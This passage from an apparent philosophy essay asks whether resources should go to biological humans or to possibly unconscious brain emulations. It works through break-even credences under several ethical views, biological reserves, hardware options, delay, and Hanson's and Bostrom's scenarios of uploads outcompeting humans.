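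Their second objection concerns people who don't exist yet. Suppose you could have a child in your twenties who would grow up risk averse and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. Whichever child you have, you will have chosen wrongly by that child's own attitude to risk, because risk aversion favours waiting and love of risk favours not waiting.

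Emulations make this worse, because their makers could choose the emulations' attitudes to risk. A company could justify a gamble by creating people who favor taking risks. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues more generally that no known principle for combining people's risk attitudes works when different choices create different populations. These objections are strong, but they don't rule out letting decision-makers use their own risk aversion.

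Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a separate problem for Buchak's theory itself. In their example, two planets have a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather end its own civilisation. It could do so now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent the gamble on the other planet too. The theory values waiting at −15.5 and acting now at −2, even though waiting seems better. This happens because the added chance of preventing both gambles takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. The theory is hard to trust completely if it can count the chance to prevent an unacceptable gamble as a drawback.

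### Other kinds of caution

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes aversion to the worst outcomes, which Buchak's theory can represent, from aversion to making no difference and aversion to unknown probabilities. Someone averse to unknown probabilities might object that 0.6 isn't a known chance like the chance of rain. They could instead use a range of credences and base their choice on the lowest. Across the four outlooks in the worked example, the lowest p for digital emulations is 0.18, which still gives emulations an expected value of 1,800. They would choose humans only if their range extended below 0.0001.

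Being cautious can also mean treating emulations as conscious. In a commentary on Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion that support different policies. Someone worried about cruelty should protect emulations even if they probably feel nothing, while someone worried about a future without conscious beings should hesitate to let emulations replace humans. These policies are compatible, but a general instruction to "be cautious about consciousness" doesn't specify either one.

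### When value has an upper limit

Bounded views hold that the value of a future has a maximum, which larger populations can approach but never exceed. Forethought's *Better Futures* sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. The value of any other future is the probability at which a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be exactly as good as that future. Forethought counts the end of humanity as extinction if nothing morally valuable replaces it, so a future in which unconscious emulations replace humanity would be worth 0.

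Let b be the value of the human option on this scale. If conscious emulations would bring about the best feasible future, which has a value of 1, the emulation option is worth p, so it is better only when p is greater than b. In one illustration, Forethought gives a common-sense utopia limited to the Solar System a value of 0.8 on a bounded view. With b at 0.8 and p at 0.6, people should keep the human civilisation, but if b were 0.5, they should choose emulations.

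How much R matters depends on how soon value levels off as population grows. We can model this by giving a population of n the value n / (n + h), where n is measured in multiples of the human option's population and h is the population that achieves half of the maximum value.

| h | Human option (b) | Emulation option, if conscious | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | Nearly 1 | 0.8 |
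| 1 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In the top two rows, increasing R from ten thousand to a trillion would change almost nothing, because there is hardly any value left to gain. The choice then depends on one's theory of consciousness. At b = 0.8, the committed functionalist, with a p of 0.92, chooses emulations, and the other three outlooks choose humans. In the bottom row, both populations are so far from the limit that the answer is the same as on the total view.

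Risk aversion has more effect when value is bounded. With r(p) = p², emulations are the better choice only when p² is greater than b. At b = 0.5, this raises the break-even credence to 0.71, so the worked example's credence of 0.6 is no longer enough.

Bounded value is attractive mainly because it avoids fanaticism without ignoring small probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the best future is worth at most a trillionth of that future's value, so it can't outweigh a good human civilisation. Many people also think a flourishing Solar System would be a wonderful future, and that spreading the same kind of life to billions of galaxies wouldn't make it billions of times better.

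The limit could apply to the whole universe or only to the difference our civilisation makes, and both versions have problems. If it applies to the whole universe, there may already be so many civilisations that ours makes only a tiny difference. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line, so R matters again. If the limit applies only to the difference our civilisation makes, it can favour one option over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

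Suffering could also change the answer. Suppose we apply the curve with h = 0.25 separately to good and bad lives, then subtract the bad total from the good. If one emulated life in 10,000 were as bad as a typical human life is good, the value of the emulation option would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.2. The same proportion of bad lives in the much smaller human population would barely reduce the human option's value of 0.8. The human option would then be better even if emulations were certainly conscious.

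Subtracting bad lives from good ones before applying the curve would avoid this. But then a vast happy population and a vast miserable one could cancel out, and adding one pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-utopia. Forethought finds both versions unattractive and concludes that views on which great futures are easy to reach are probably wrong. That makes b = 0.8 look too high, though it doesn't establish a lower figure.

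Someone unsure whether value is bounded could average the competing views. In Forethought's example, three views have equal credence, and the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001 under them. The average is about 0.53, so a p of 0.6 would narrowly favour emulations. But this calculation gives the gap between extinction and the best future equal weight under all three views. Forethought shows that other ways of comparing the views can give very different results, so this one isn't reliable.

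### Variety and copies

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by William MacAskill with Christian Tarsney, offers a reason for value to level off. It compares possible experiences to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience someone has brightens its own point and the area around it, but near-duplicates add less and less light. A future full of copies of one blissful mind would leave most of the wheel dark.

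In a simplified version with nine regions, endless copies of one kind of experience can be worth at most 6, while a varied population can approach 9. If emulations were all copies, the emulation option at p = 0.6 would be worth at most 3.6, or 0.4 of the maximum. A human civilisation that achieved half the maximum would be worth more. Varied emulations could do better, and might have kinds of experience that no human brain can support. In the full theory, value is also roughly proportional to population until near-duplicates become very common, so the theory doesn't automatically make b high.

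*The Reified Referent* objects that a change can't make the world better if no individual gains from it. Replacing some happy copies with different, equally happy people increases variety without making anyone better off. This objection is most persuasive to people who think something can be good only if it is good for someone. Others may still share MacAskill's sense that endless repetition would waste most of what a universe could contain.

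### Average, critical-level and variable-value views

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or another irreversible outcome that is about as bad. Whether an empty future qualifies depends partly on how good it would have been to fill it with people.

On an average view, a future is better when its people have higher average welfare, however many of them there are. Ten thousand conscious emulations are no better than one human whose life is equally good. If an empty future is worth 0, the emulation option is worth 0.6 and the human option 1. The emulation option is better only if emulations' lives are more than two-thirds better than human lives.

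But an average over nobody is undefined, so we have to choose the value of 0 for an empty future separately. We could avoid this by averaging over everyone who has ever lived. Suppose people up to now have averaged 0.5 and a long human future would raise the overall average almost to 1. An empty future would leave it at 0.5, a serious loss. If the past average were already 1, an empty future would be no loss. The objection about ancient Egypt therefore applies to this view too.

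Another problem for average views is that they can rank adding one life that isn't worth living above adding two mildly good lives. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* gives an example involving copies of one person, but the arithmetic is the same for different people. If there is one life with a welfare of 13, adding two lives at 1 lowers the average to 5, while adding a single life at −1 lowers it only to 6.

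Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, c, from the welfare of each life before adding up the total. With c = 0.5 and w = 1, each human or emulated life counts for half as much as before, so the break-even credence is still 0.0001. An empty future is a great loss in this case. But if emulated lives had a welfare of 0.4, each would count as −0.1, and the emulation option would have an expected value of −600. On these views, an empty future would then be better than a galaxy of conscious people whose lives were mildly good but below the critical level.

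Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Each extra life adds less than the one before, so the break-even credences in the table for bounded value also apply here when w = 1. But better lives can still add value after extra lives have stopped adding it. If b is 0.8 and emulated lives are twice as good as human ones, the emulation option is worth nearly 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it is the better option.

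### What existing people could gain or lose

According to person-affecting views, one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. Many people who hold such a view also deny that being created benefits anyone. If they are right, we have no reason to create ten billion humans or a hundred trillion emulations for their own sake, and an empty future isn't bad for the people who never exist. On some of these views, creating miserable people is still bad, which makes an empty future safer than either population.

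An empty future could still be a disaster for people alive today. Someone might let a scanner destroy their brain because they expect to wake up in a computer. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that if welfare consists of good and bad experiences, an unconscious upload is worthless to that person. Even a conscious upload helps them only if it is related to them in the way that matters in survival. Many philosophers think this relation is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories and other mental connections.

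Duplicating the upload makes large numbers relevant again. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one upload that lives for four years with two that live for three years each, all equally happy. Two uploads are better if the person's benefit is the sum across copies (six years against four), but one is better if it is the average (four years against three).

They defend the sum by starting with the single upload that lives for four years and adding a second that lives for one. The extra upload shouldn't make the outcome worse for the original person. Shortening the first life by one year and lengthening the second by two then seems like an improvement. The result is two three-year lives, which must therefore be better than the single four-year life.

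Suppose a person can swap their remaining life for 10,000 equally long emulated ones, and emulations have a 60 per cent chance of being conscious (p = 0.6). On this view, the swap has an expected value of 6,000 lives if uploading certainly preserves what matters, but only 1,800 if the chance of preserving it is 30 per cent. If benefits are averaged across copies rather than summed, the swap is worth at most 0.6 of a life and the person should refuse.

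A single very long-lived upload may add much less value than its lifespan suggests. If the relation that matters weakens by 1 per cent a year, even an endless life is worth only 99 years at full strength. Extra copies avoid this limit because each starts with a close connection to the original person. But the argument works only if people care about thousands of separate successors as they care about their own future, and someone who finds that implausible has a good reason to reject adding up the value of the copies' lives.

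It may also be possible to use the scan without relying on digital minds being conscious. Gustafsson and Kosonen describe "biological uploading", in which a machine builds a new human body and brain from the scan. The new person would be about as certain to be conscious as any other human. If survival depends on psychological continuity, the original person could survive this way without accepting the 40 per cent risk. If it instead requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, a replica probably wouldn't be enough.

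### When suffering counts for more

Knutsson rejects the assumption that more happiness for some people can counterbalance suffering for others. A negative utilitarian goes further and counts only suffering, so an empty future is the best outcome in the original table.

If a conscious emulation suffers as much as a human, the emulation option has 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000 times as much expected suffering as the human option. Someone who wants to minimize expected suffering should therefore choose humans in the worked example, though they would hope that the emulations felt nothing. The emulation option has less expected suffering only when p is below 0.0001. This is the same break-even credence as on the total view, but the verdicts on either side of it are reversed. Emulations could also be the better choice at p = 0.6 if their designers reduced suffering to less than one six-thousandth of the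 human level.

The table gives the verdicts with R = 10,000 and w = 1. Except in the last row, emulations win above the break-even credence.

| Rule or view | Break-even credence | Verdict at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 0.0001 | Emulations |
| Total welfare, with r(p) = p² | 0.01 | Emulations |
| Bounded value, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | Emulations |
| Bounded value, b = 0.5, with r(p) = p² | 0.71 | Humans |
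| Bounded value, b = 0.8 | 0.8 | Humans |
| Average view, with an empty future worth 0 | 1 | Humans |
| Critical-level view, c = 0.5 | 0.0001 | Emulations |
| Variable-value view | About b, if value levels off early | Humans if b is above 0.6 |
| Person-affecting view, new people only | None | Neither |
| Existing person's upload, copies summed, survival certain | 0.0001 | Emulations |
| Existing person's upload, copies averaged | 1 | Humans |
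| Suffering-focused view, equal suffering per life | 0.0001, with emulations winning below it | Humans |

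## Dividing resources, choosing hardware and deciding when to commit

A civilisation could divide its resources between biological humans and emulations, although under most decision rules for this choice, only one would get them. It could also run the emulations on hardware that could support consciousness according to more theories, or wait until it knows more.

### What a biological reserve would cost

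Let s be the biological share, the fraction of resources kept for biological humans. Even a very small s would support many people. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so if humans kept Earth and emulations used the rest, there would be almost as many emulations as if they used all of it. With Newberry's figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans for the whole Solar System, a 1 per cent reserve would hold 2 × 10¹⁷ people, about 20 million times Earth's projected population.

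If the reserve lasted, the chance of a completely empty future would fall from 40 per cent to zero, but the future could still be nearly empty, as in the "tragic curtailment" scenario. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that it would be a disaster if beings with worthwhile lives kept what they had while others took everything else, because so much opportunity would be lost.

Someone who values lives linearly, so that twice as many are twice as good, has no reason to keep a reserve for the sake of the people in it. Give the all-human future a value of 1. With p = 0.6 and R = 10,000,

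expected value = s + 0.6 × 10,000 × (1 − s) = 6,000 − 5,999s

This is highest when s is 0. With linear value, the best plan gives everything to one side, except at the break-even credence, where every division is equally good. Keeping Earth for humans sacrifices only a small fraction of the total, but it gives up thousands of expected lives for each one it protects.

A linear valuer might still want the reserve as insurance. If emulations feel nothing, the surviving humans have a probability q of discovering this and taking back the rest of the Solar System. The insurance is worth 0.4 × q. Keeping Earth means reserving one two-billionth of the resources, which gives up 6,000 / (2 × 10⁹), or 0.000003, in value, so it is worthwhile if q is more than about 1 in 130,000. A 1 per cent reserve would give up 60, and the insurance could never be worth more than 0.4, so a linear valuer could justify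 reserving Earth but not 1 per cent of the Solar System.

### How large the biological share should be

Many people would say that the first trillion conscious lives matter more than the next trillion. One way to express this is to make value the logarithm of total conscious life, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Measured against the all-human population, conscious life totals s + R(1 − s) if emulations are conscious and s if they aren't, so

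expected value = p × ln(s + R(1 − s)) + (1 − p) × ln(s)

Giving humans slightly more raises the second term and lowers the first. The best share is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

(1 − p) / s = p(R − 1) / (s + R(1 − s))

Solving for s gives

s = (1 − p) × R / (R − 1)

with s set to 1 whenever the formula gives more than 1.

At p = 0.6, the best share for humans, s, is 0.40 if R is 10,000 and 0.50 if R is 5. Once R is large, s is very close to 1 − p, so better computers hardly change it. At an R of 10,000, the committed functionalist would keep 8 per cent for humans, the biological naturalist 74 per cent and the supporter of IIT 82 per cent.

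The formula allocates everything to humans when p is at or below 1/R, which is also the break-even credence under linear value. Above that point, the linear valuer allocates everything to emulations, while the logarithmic valuer keeps some resources for humans unless p is exactly 1.

The logarithmic valuer never gives up the reserve because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes even a tiny chance of an empty future intolerable. That is hard to accept. We can avoid it by counting conscious life that would exist whatever we chose, such as past people or aliens. If this other life amounts to B times the all-human population, then for large R,

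s ≈ (1 − p) − pB

with s set to 0 whenever this is negative. The 100 billion or so people who have already lived are too few to matter next to 2 × 10¹⁹. But if alien civilisations made B equal to 0.1, the share would fall to 0.34, and if B were more than two-thirds, the best reserve would be nothing at all. The right size for a human reserve would then depend on how many aliens there are, a problem like the one that ancient Egyptians raise for bounded views.

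The logarithm is one member of a family of "isoelastic" value functions, which set the value of a population x at x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ). Here γ is the curvature, or how quickly additional lives lose value. A γ of 0 is linear, and a γ of 1 corresponds to the logarithm. The best share is

s = R / (R − 1 + K), where K = [p(R − 1) / (1 − p)]^(1/γ)

again with a maximum of 1. The table gives the results for R = 10,000.

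| Curvature | s at p = 0.18 | s at p = 0.6 | s at p = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000008 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Curvature matters much more than credence here. At a curvature of 2, even the committed functionalist keeps 97 per cent of the resources for humans, while at 0.5 even the supporter of IIT gives nearly everything to emulations. Two people who agree about consciousness could therefore still want very different futures because they disagree about the value of extra lives.

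A curvature of 2 seems too high, because it implies that halving the human population would be as bad as adding infinitely many good lives would be good. A curvature of 0.5 implies that four times as many lives are twice as good, which is easier to believe. Its tiny share is also less harsh than it looks, since 0.00004 of the resources in Newberry's Solar System scenario would still support nearly a quadrillion people.

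Dividing the resources also helps people who think value has an upper limit. In the earlier example where the all-human future has 0.8 of the maximum value, giving everything to emulations at p = 0.6 is worth 0.6. Giving emulations 1 per cent of the resources and humans the rest is worth about 0.92, which is better than giving everything to either group. At an R of 10,000, that 1 per cent would run about 100 emulations for every human.

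The same 1 per cent would be dangerous if emulated lives were miserable, because the sufferers would greatly outnumber the humans. A mixed future protects against a world without consciousness, but someone who mainly fears suffering may still want no emulations.

### Choosing hardware that more theories accept

Better hardware could raise p. One option between a human and a machine is living neural tissue. This could be a full-sized human brain, or an equivalent network grown from human cells, that a machine keeps alive and supplies with sensory input. The credences for tissue in the table are illustrative. The other credences, and the weights used to calculate p, come from the worked example.

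| | Functionalism | Weak biological naturalism | Strong biological naturalism | IIT | Other physical theories | p | Lives for the resources of one human life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Living neural tissue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 | At most about 5 |
| Neuromorphic emulations | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Unknown |
| Digital emulations | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | From billions to far less than 1 |

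Living brain tissue is the only artificial option that strong biological naturalists might accept, but its energy savings are limited and it can't be copied like a file. A brain uses about 20 of the 100 watts a person gets from food, so removing the body would let the same energy support at most five times as many people, and fewer once the life-support machines are counted.

Tissue gets less than 1 under strong biological naturalism because its cells would be alive but might have no body to maintain. A brain in a tank might not satisfy theories that tie experience to self-maintenance if pumps and filters alone kept it alive.

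The figure for digital emulations is vague because nobody knows how much detail they need. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. The low end of that range gave the R of 2.5 billion on computers near the physical limit. At the high end, one emulation would use as much energy as 400,000 people in space habitats, so scale would be no reason to build emulations.

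Neuromorphic hardware might use less energy than a conventional computer. Chandaria and colleagues describe chips whose artificial neurons fire only when they receive enough input, and which store and process data in the same components instead of moving it back and forth. But a neuromorphic machine, unlike a digital one, needs physical parts for every neuron. And if Seth is right that what such chips do depends closely on their material, a mind running on one would be much harder to copy.

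Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 justifies up to 17 per cent more energy per life if value is linear, and far more if it is logarithmic. In the logarithmic case, with the human share at its best level for each type of hardware, neuromorphic emulations are the better choice even if the same energy runs only about 2,500 of them instead of 10,000 digital ones. The best human share also falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

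Building both kinds of emulation would provide little extra insurance, because every theory in the table is at least as favourable to neuromorphic emulations as to digital ones. If neuromorphic emulations are conscious whenever digital ones are, adding digital emulations to a neuromorphic population does nothing to reduce the 30 per cent chance of an empty future. If consciousness requires life, only living beings could prevent that outcome.

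The gap between digital and neuromorphic emulations may also be larger than the table suggests. Global workspace theory usually counts as functionalist, but Chandaria and colleagues point out that its supporters can interpret it as a claim about physical causes. In the brain, information becomes widely available when groups of neurons suddenly lock into self-sustaining activity. A supporter could think that consciousness depends on this physical event and not merely on the algorithm that describes it. If a fifth of the weight on functionalism belonged to views like this, which might have the same implications for hardware as IIT, p would fall from about 0.59 to 0.49 for digital emulations but only from 0.71 to 0.68 for neuromorphic ones.

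Chandaria and colleagues also consider whether a conventional computer could have the right causal structure at the level of large modules. In such a machine, many modules would read and write a shared state, a change to one would spread widely, and cutting a few key links would make the whole system fail. Engineers could design a computer this way, although IIT's supporters would still want to know whether it produced a single large complex.

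According to Campero and colleagues, even inactive elements count towards a system's causal structure under IIT. If IIT is correct, an engineer who saved energy on neuromorphic hardware by removing circuits that never fired might change what an emulation felt without changing anything it did.

Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who thinks the material matters should identify what it does, because another material might do the same thing. If exact continuous dynamics matter, for example, an emulation has to reproduce them. This advice is useful for choosing hardware, because a specific physical process that engineers can check for might justify giving up three-quarters of the population, while being "more like a brain" is too vague a reason.

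Some theories not in the table locate consciousness in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues note that on these views a simulated environment may not be enough, because its obstacles are only programmed parameters. An emulation with a robot body could meet this requirement even if the brain in a tank did not.

An emulation could have a body and still use little energy. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain that ran 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. For each subjective year, that brain would use about as much energy as a 0.06-watt device uses in a year. But Hanson assumed that a brain at normal speed needs only 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the saving would disappear if emulations needed much more detail.

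Seth thinks nobody should deliberately try to create conscious machines, because they could suffer on an enormous scale. Hardware that raises p also raises that risk. If emulated lives were likely to be bad, the best hardware would be the kind that is unconscious according to almost every theory.

### What waiting costs and what it could gain

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives a civilisation loses for every second it delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each powered 10⁴² operations per second and a mind needed 10¹⁷, a century's delay would lose 10³⁸ emulated lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

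Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Losing ten million years of settlement, or 1 per cent of a billion-year future, is about as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the probability of losing that whole future. If the future is longer, avoiding that rise would justify an even longer delay. A thousand-year wait would lose only a millionth of a billion-year future.

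What waiting could gain depends on how likely new information is to change the decision. Suppose people could learn for certain whether emulations are conscious. With linear value and an R of 5, choosing emulations now is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Learning first is worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

because people would switch to humans if emulations felt nothing. The extra 0.4 would justify giving up almost 12 per cent of the future, or nearly 120 million years out of a billion.

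With an R of 10,000, the same knowledge raises the expected value only from 6,000 to 6,000.4. The proportional gain is much smaller because the human future that people would fall back on is worth so little compared with the emulated one. The gain would still justify waiting about 67,000 years if delay had no other drawback.

Real evidence would be weaker. Suppose a research programme has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if emulations are conscious and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. Starting from p = 0.6, a favourable result raises p to 0.87 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.16. At an R of 5, the unfavourable result would make humans the better choice, so the research would raise the expected value from 3 to 3.08. At an R of 10,000, a linear valuer would choose emulations after either result, so the research would be worth nothing to them.

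Someone with logarithmic value would gain much more, because they could adjust the human share instead of switching entirely between humans and emulations. At an R of 10,000, they would keep 13 per cent for humans after a favourable result and 84 per cent after an unfavourable one. To them, the research would be as good as having 31 per cent more conscious life, whether or not emulations turned out to be conscious.

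Delay also leaves more time for a catastrophe, which could be a far greater loss than the starlight. Newberry estimates that humanity would last about a million years on Earth if it faced only natural risks. Waiting a thousand years would then carry roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of natural extinction. That expected loss is a thousand times the loss from the delay itself and about 15 times the gain from perfect knowledge in the linear case with R = 10,000. Risks that people create are probably much larger. One expert estimate that Newberry cites is a 17 per cent total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century.

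These risks count against waiting only if emulations would reduce them. In a later blog post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson argues that emulations, or "ems", would survive biological disasters especially well and make civilisation richer, and so harder to destroy. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay in Scientific American, replies that if emulations were packed into a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, a few large bombs could kill them all in a war. Biological humans could also spread into space habitats while they waited, which would protect them from disasters on Earth without settling the question about emulations.

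Waiting doesn't help if it brings no relevant evidence. If each possible result is as likely when emulations are conscious as when they are not, p stays at 0.6 however long people study the question. This could happen if research ruled out every theory except functionalism and strong biological naturalism, since tests of an emulation's behaviour could not tell the two apart. Before agreeing to a delay, people should be able to name a result that would change their plans and a date by which they expect it.

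A small trial could still narrow down R and show whether emulations seemed content, though apparent contentment would be evidence about their welfare only if they were conscious.

A badly designed delay could make things worse. Hanson expects the calmest transition if computing power is the last technology to mature, because the first emulations would then be expensive and spread slowly. If models of brain cells came last, computers would already be cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations. Pausing neuroscience while chips improved would therefore make the transition more sudden. It would also stop much of the research that might show what consciousness depends on. The Scientific American essay considers restricting neuroscience and brain imaging but concludes that their medical and other benefits probably outweigh the risks for now.

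Bostrom also points out that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry, since no one can benefit from a technology that arrives after they die. A person who hopes to upload might instead have their brain preserved and wait for better evidence, if preservation keeps enough of the brain's structure.

### How voluntary uploading could empty the reserve

A plan that sets aside 40 per cent of the Solar System for humans depends on people wanting to remain human. The emulations would say that uploading had gone well, whether or not they felt anything, and could offer backups, faster thought and perhaps endless life. The remaining humans might then upload without anyone forcing them.

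Even slow uploading could nearly eliminate the biological population. Suppose that 10 per cent of each generation uploads before having children, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. A population of 10 billion would fall below 10,000 after about 131 generations, or roughly 4,000 years, which is a very short time compared with the life of a star.

The decline might stop by itself. People who refused to upload would have more biological children, and if they passed on their reluctance, it would become more common. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that has grown quickly because it opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. But Bostrom also warns that for values to survive millions of years, they would have to pass from one generation to the next with very little loss. A reserve that depended on each generation continuing to distrust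 uploading would therefore not be very safe.

### How emulations could displace humans

Emulations could also take over without persuading anyone to join them. Hanson's 1994 article describes how this might begin, using an upload who works as a contract lawyer:

1. She is willing to make a copy of herself if the copy can earn enough to have a life worth living.
2. The copy needs no childhood or training and can borrow the money for its own computer, so there is little to delay it.
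3. While contract lawyers earn more than she requires, she and her copies keep making more copies.
4. Their competition pushes the wage down to the lowest amount that she, or any similar upload, will accept.

If even a few uploads reasoned this way, much of the profession would soon consist of copies of one person, and human lawyers would have to accept the same low wage or leave. The process would also favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard and short. Lenders would speed up the process by looking for people willing to work on those terms.

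Hanson thinks total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares, land and loans to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. Suppose someone gets 70 per cent of their income from wages and 30 per cent from investments. If their wages vanished and their investment income quadrupled, they would be 20 per cent better off. Someone who lived entirely on wages would have no income. Hanson advises people to diversify before the change comes, and expects the descendants of those who don't upload to be "rich but marginalized".

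Econlib reaches a similar conclusion, since biological humans would own much more than their own labour, including land and large numbers of robots. The Scientific American essay argues that this is too optimistic, because uploads much cleverer than humans would probably find a way to take the income from those investments too. Humans would then survive only if uploads chose to support them.

Econlib (2016) criticises *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on the subject, on different grounds. It estimates that the book gives biological humans about 2 per cent of its space, and says that someone truly agnostic about the philosophy of mind would have given them half. This matters for the mixed plan because growing wealth among emulations may make up for a smaller role for humans if emulations are conscious, but only the fate of the humans counts if they aren't.

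Bostrom distinguishes two ways humans might be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or keep everything they have while their share of the total shrinks. Secure property rights could prevent the first but not the second, because most of the universe has no owner yet. A human share of 40 per cent of the Solar System would become a negligible share of the galaxy if emulations claimed every other star first. Preserving a fixed share therefore requires dividing the stars before anyone starts claiming them.

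Hanson's case that uploads would respect property depends on their living among humans. Short people could in principle rise up and kill tall people, but the two groups live and work together, and short people would know that some other group might be next. Hanson argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he opposes banishing uploads to space or the seabed. This is a serious problem for a reserve, because it would separate humans from emulations. Trade and shared ownership across its borders might help, but they would also expose humans to competition from emulations.

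### Choices that later evidence could not reverse

A mixed plan is most useful if people can change the shares as they learn more, but some early choices would be very hard to undo. If a probe left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and people decided a thousand years later to recall it, a radio signal would take another 99,000 years to catch up. By then the probe might have settled thousands of stars.

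Political arrangements could be just as hard to reverse. If researchers eventually found that digital emulations felt nothing, they would have to tell a vast population of apparent people, many with property and perhaps votes, that emulations have no interests. The emulations would disagree, and would probably have most of the money and the fastest researchers. Hanson also expects the earliest uploads to have a lasting advantage through experience and cheap copying, so copies of a few dozen people might make up most of the workforce. If those first uploads ran on digital hardware, they would have little reason to pay for any other kind.

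### Warning signs and safeguards

Problems like these would probably be visible before they became irreversible. The signs and safeguards in the table are suggestions, except for those from Hanson or Bostrom.

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the reserve | Births no longer make up for deaths and uploads | Let people upload only near the end of their lives, or use scans that leave the brain intact |
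| Humans lose their income | Most humans live on wages, or on payments that emulations can stop | Give every human a share in land and companies before wages fall (close to Hanson's advice) |
| Emulations become less brain-like | New designs leave out biological detail to save energy | Set minimum standards and let humans inspect the hardware |
| Settlement runs ahead of the evidence | Probes leave before anyone has agreed how to divide the stars | Delay distant settlement until the rules are enforceable (Bostrom) |

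Uploading late in life seems to take especially little from the reserve, even if every upload is unconscious, because people would already have raised children and lived most of their biological lives. But younger people might have the most to gain from uploading early, both in wages and in years of fast thought.

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" to guard against unwanted changes in an upload's values. Before altering itself, an upload would give someone it trusted, perhaps an unaltered copy, the power to reverse the change. This could protect an upload's personality, but an unconscious copy couldn't help detect that consciousness was missing, so some of the overseers would have to be biological humans.

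Both Bostrom and Hanson prefer taxes to bans. Bostrom discusses taxing minds that outsource their mental functions and subsidising those that stay whole. The same method could support biological humans. Hanson thinks governments could tax uploads and copies to compensate people who lose out, but he notes in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. If emulations are conscious, a large subsidy for humans could therefore be quite unfair. Hanson also warns that very heavy taxes could provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent.

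Voluntary donations probably wouldn't be enough to secure a conscious future. Bostrom compares the survival of beings with worthwhile lives to other public goods, which everybody enjoys whether or not they pay. Each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so a million people could all want that future and still fail to fund it. A compulsory conservation fund could solve that problem within one country.

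This problem would be harder to solve across many countries. A country that taxed its most productive emulations to support humans would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and competition would eventually undo its policy. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, could control this process. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code, and it could leave most of life unregulated. But Bostrom admits that creating one might also allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent.

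That danger is a strong reason not to build a singleton merely to protect a reserve, at least while emulations are still far off. A narrower agreement on who may launch interstellar probes, and on what hardware, would need much less power over people's lives. Delaying the probes would lose little, by Bostrom's arithmetic. But the agreement would have to include everyone able to launch one, because a single defector could start copying itself across the galaxy.
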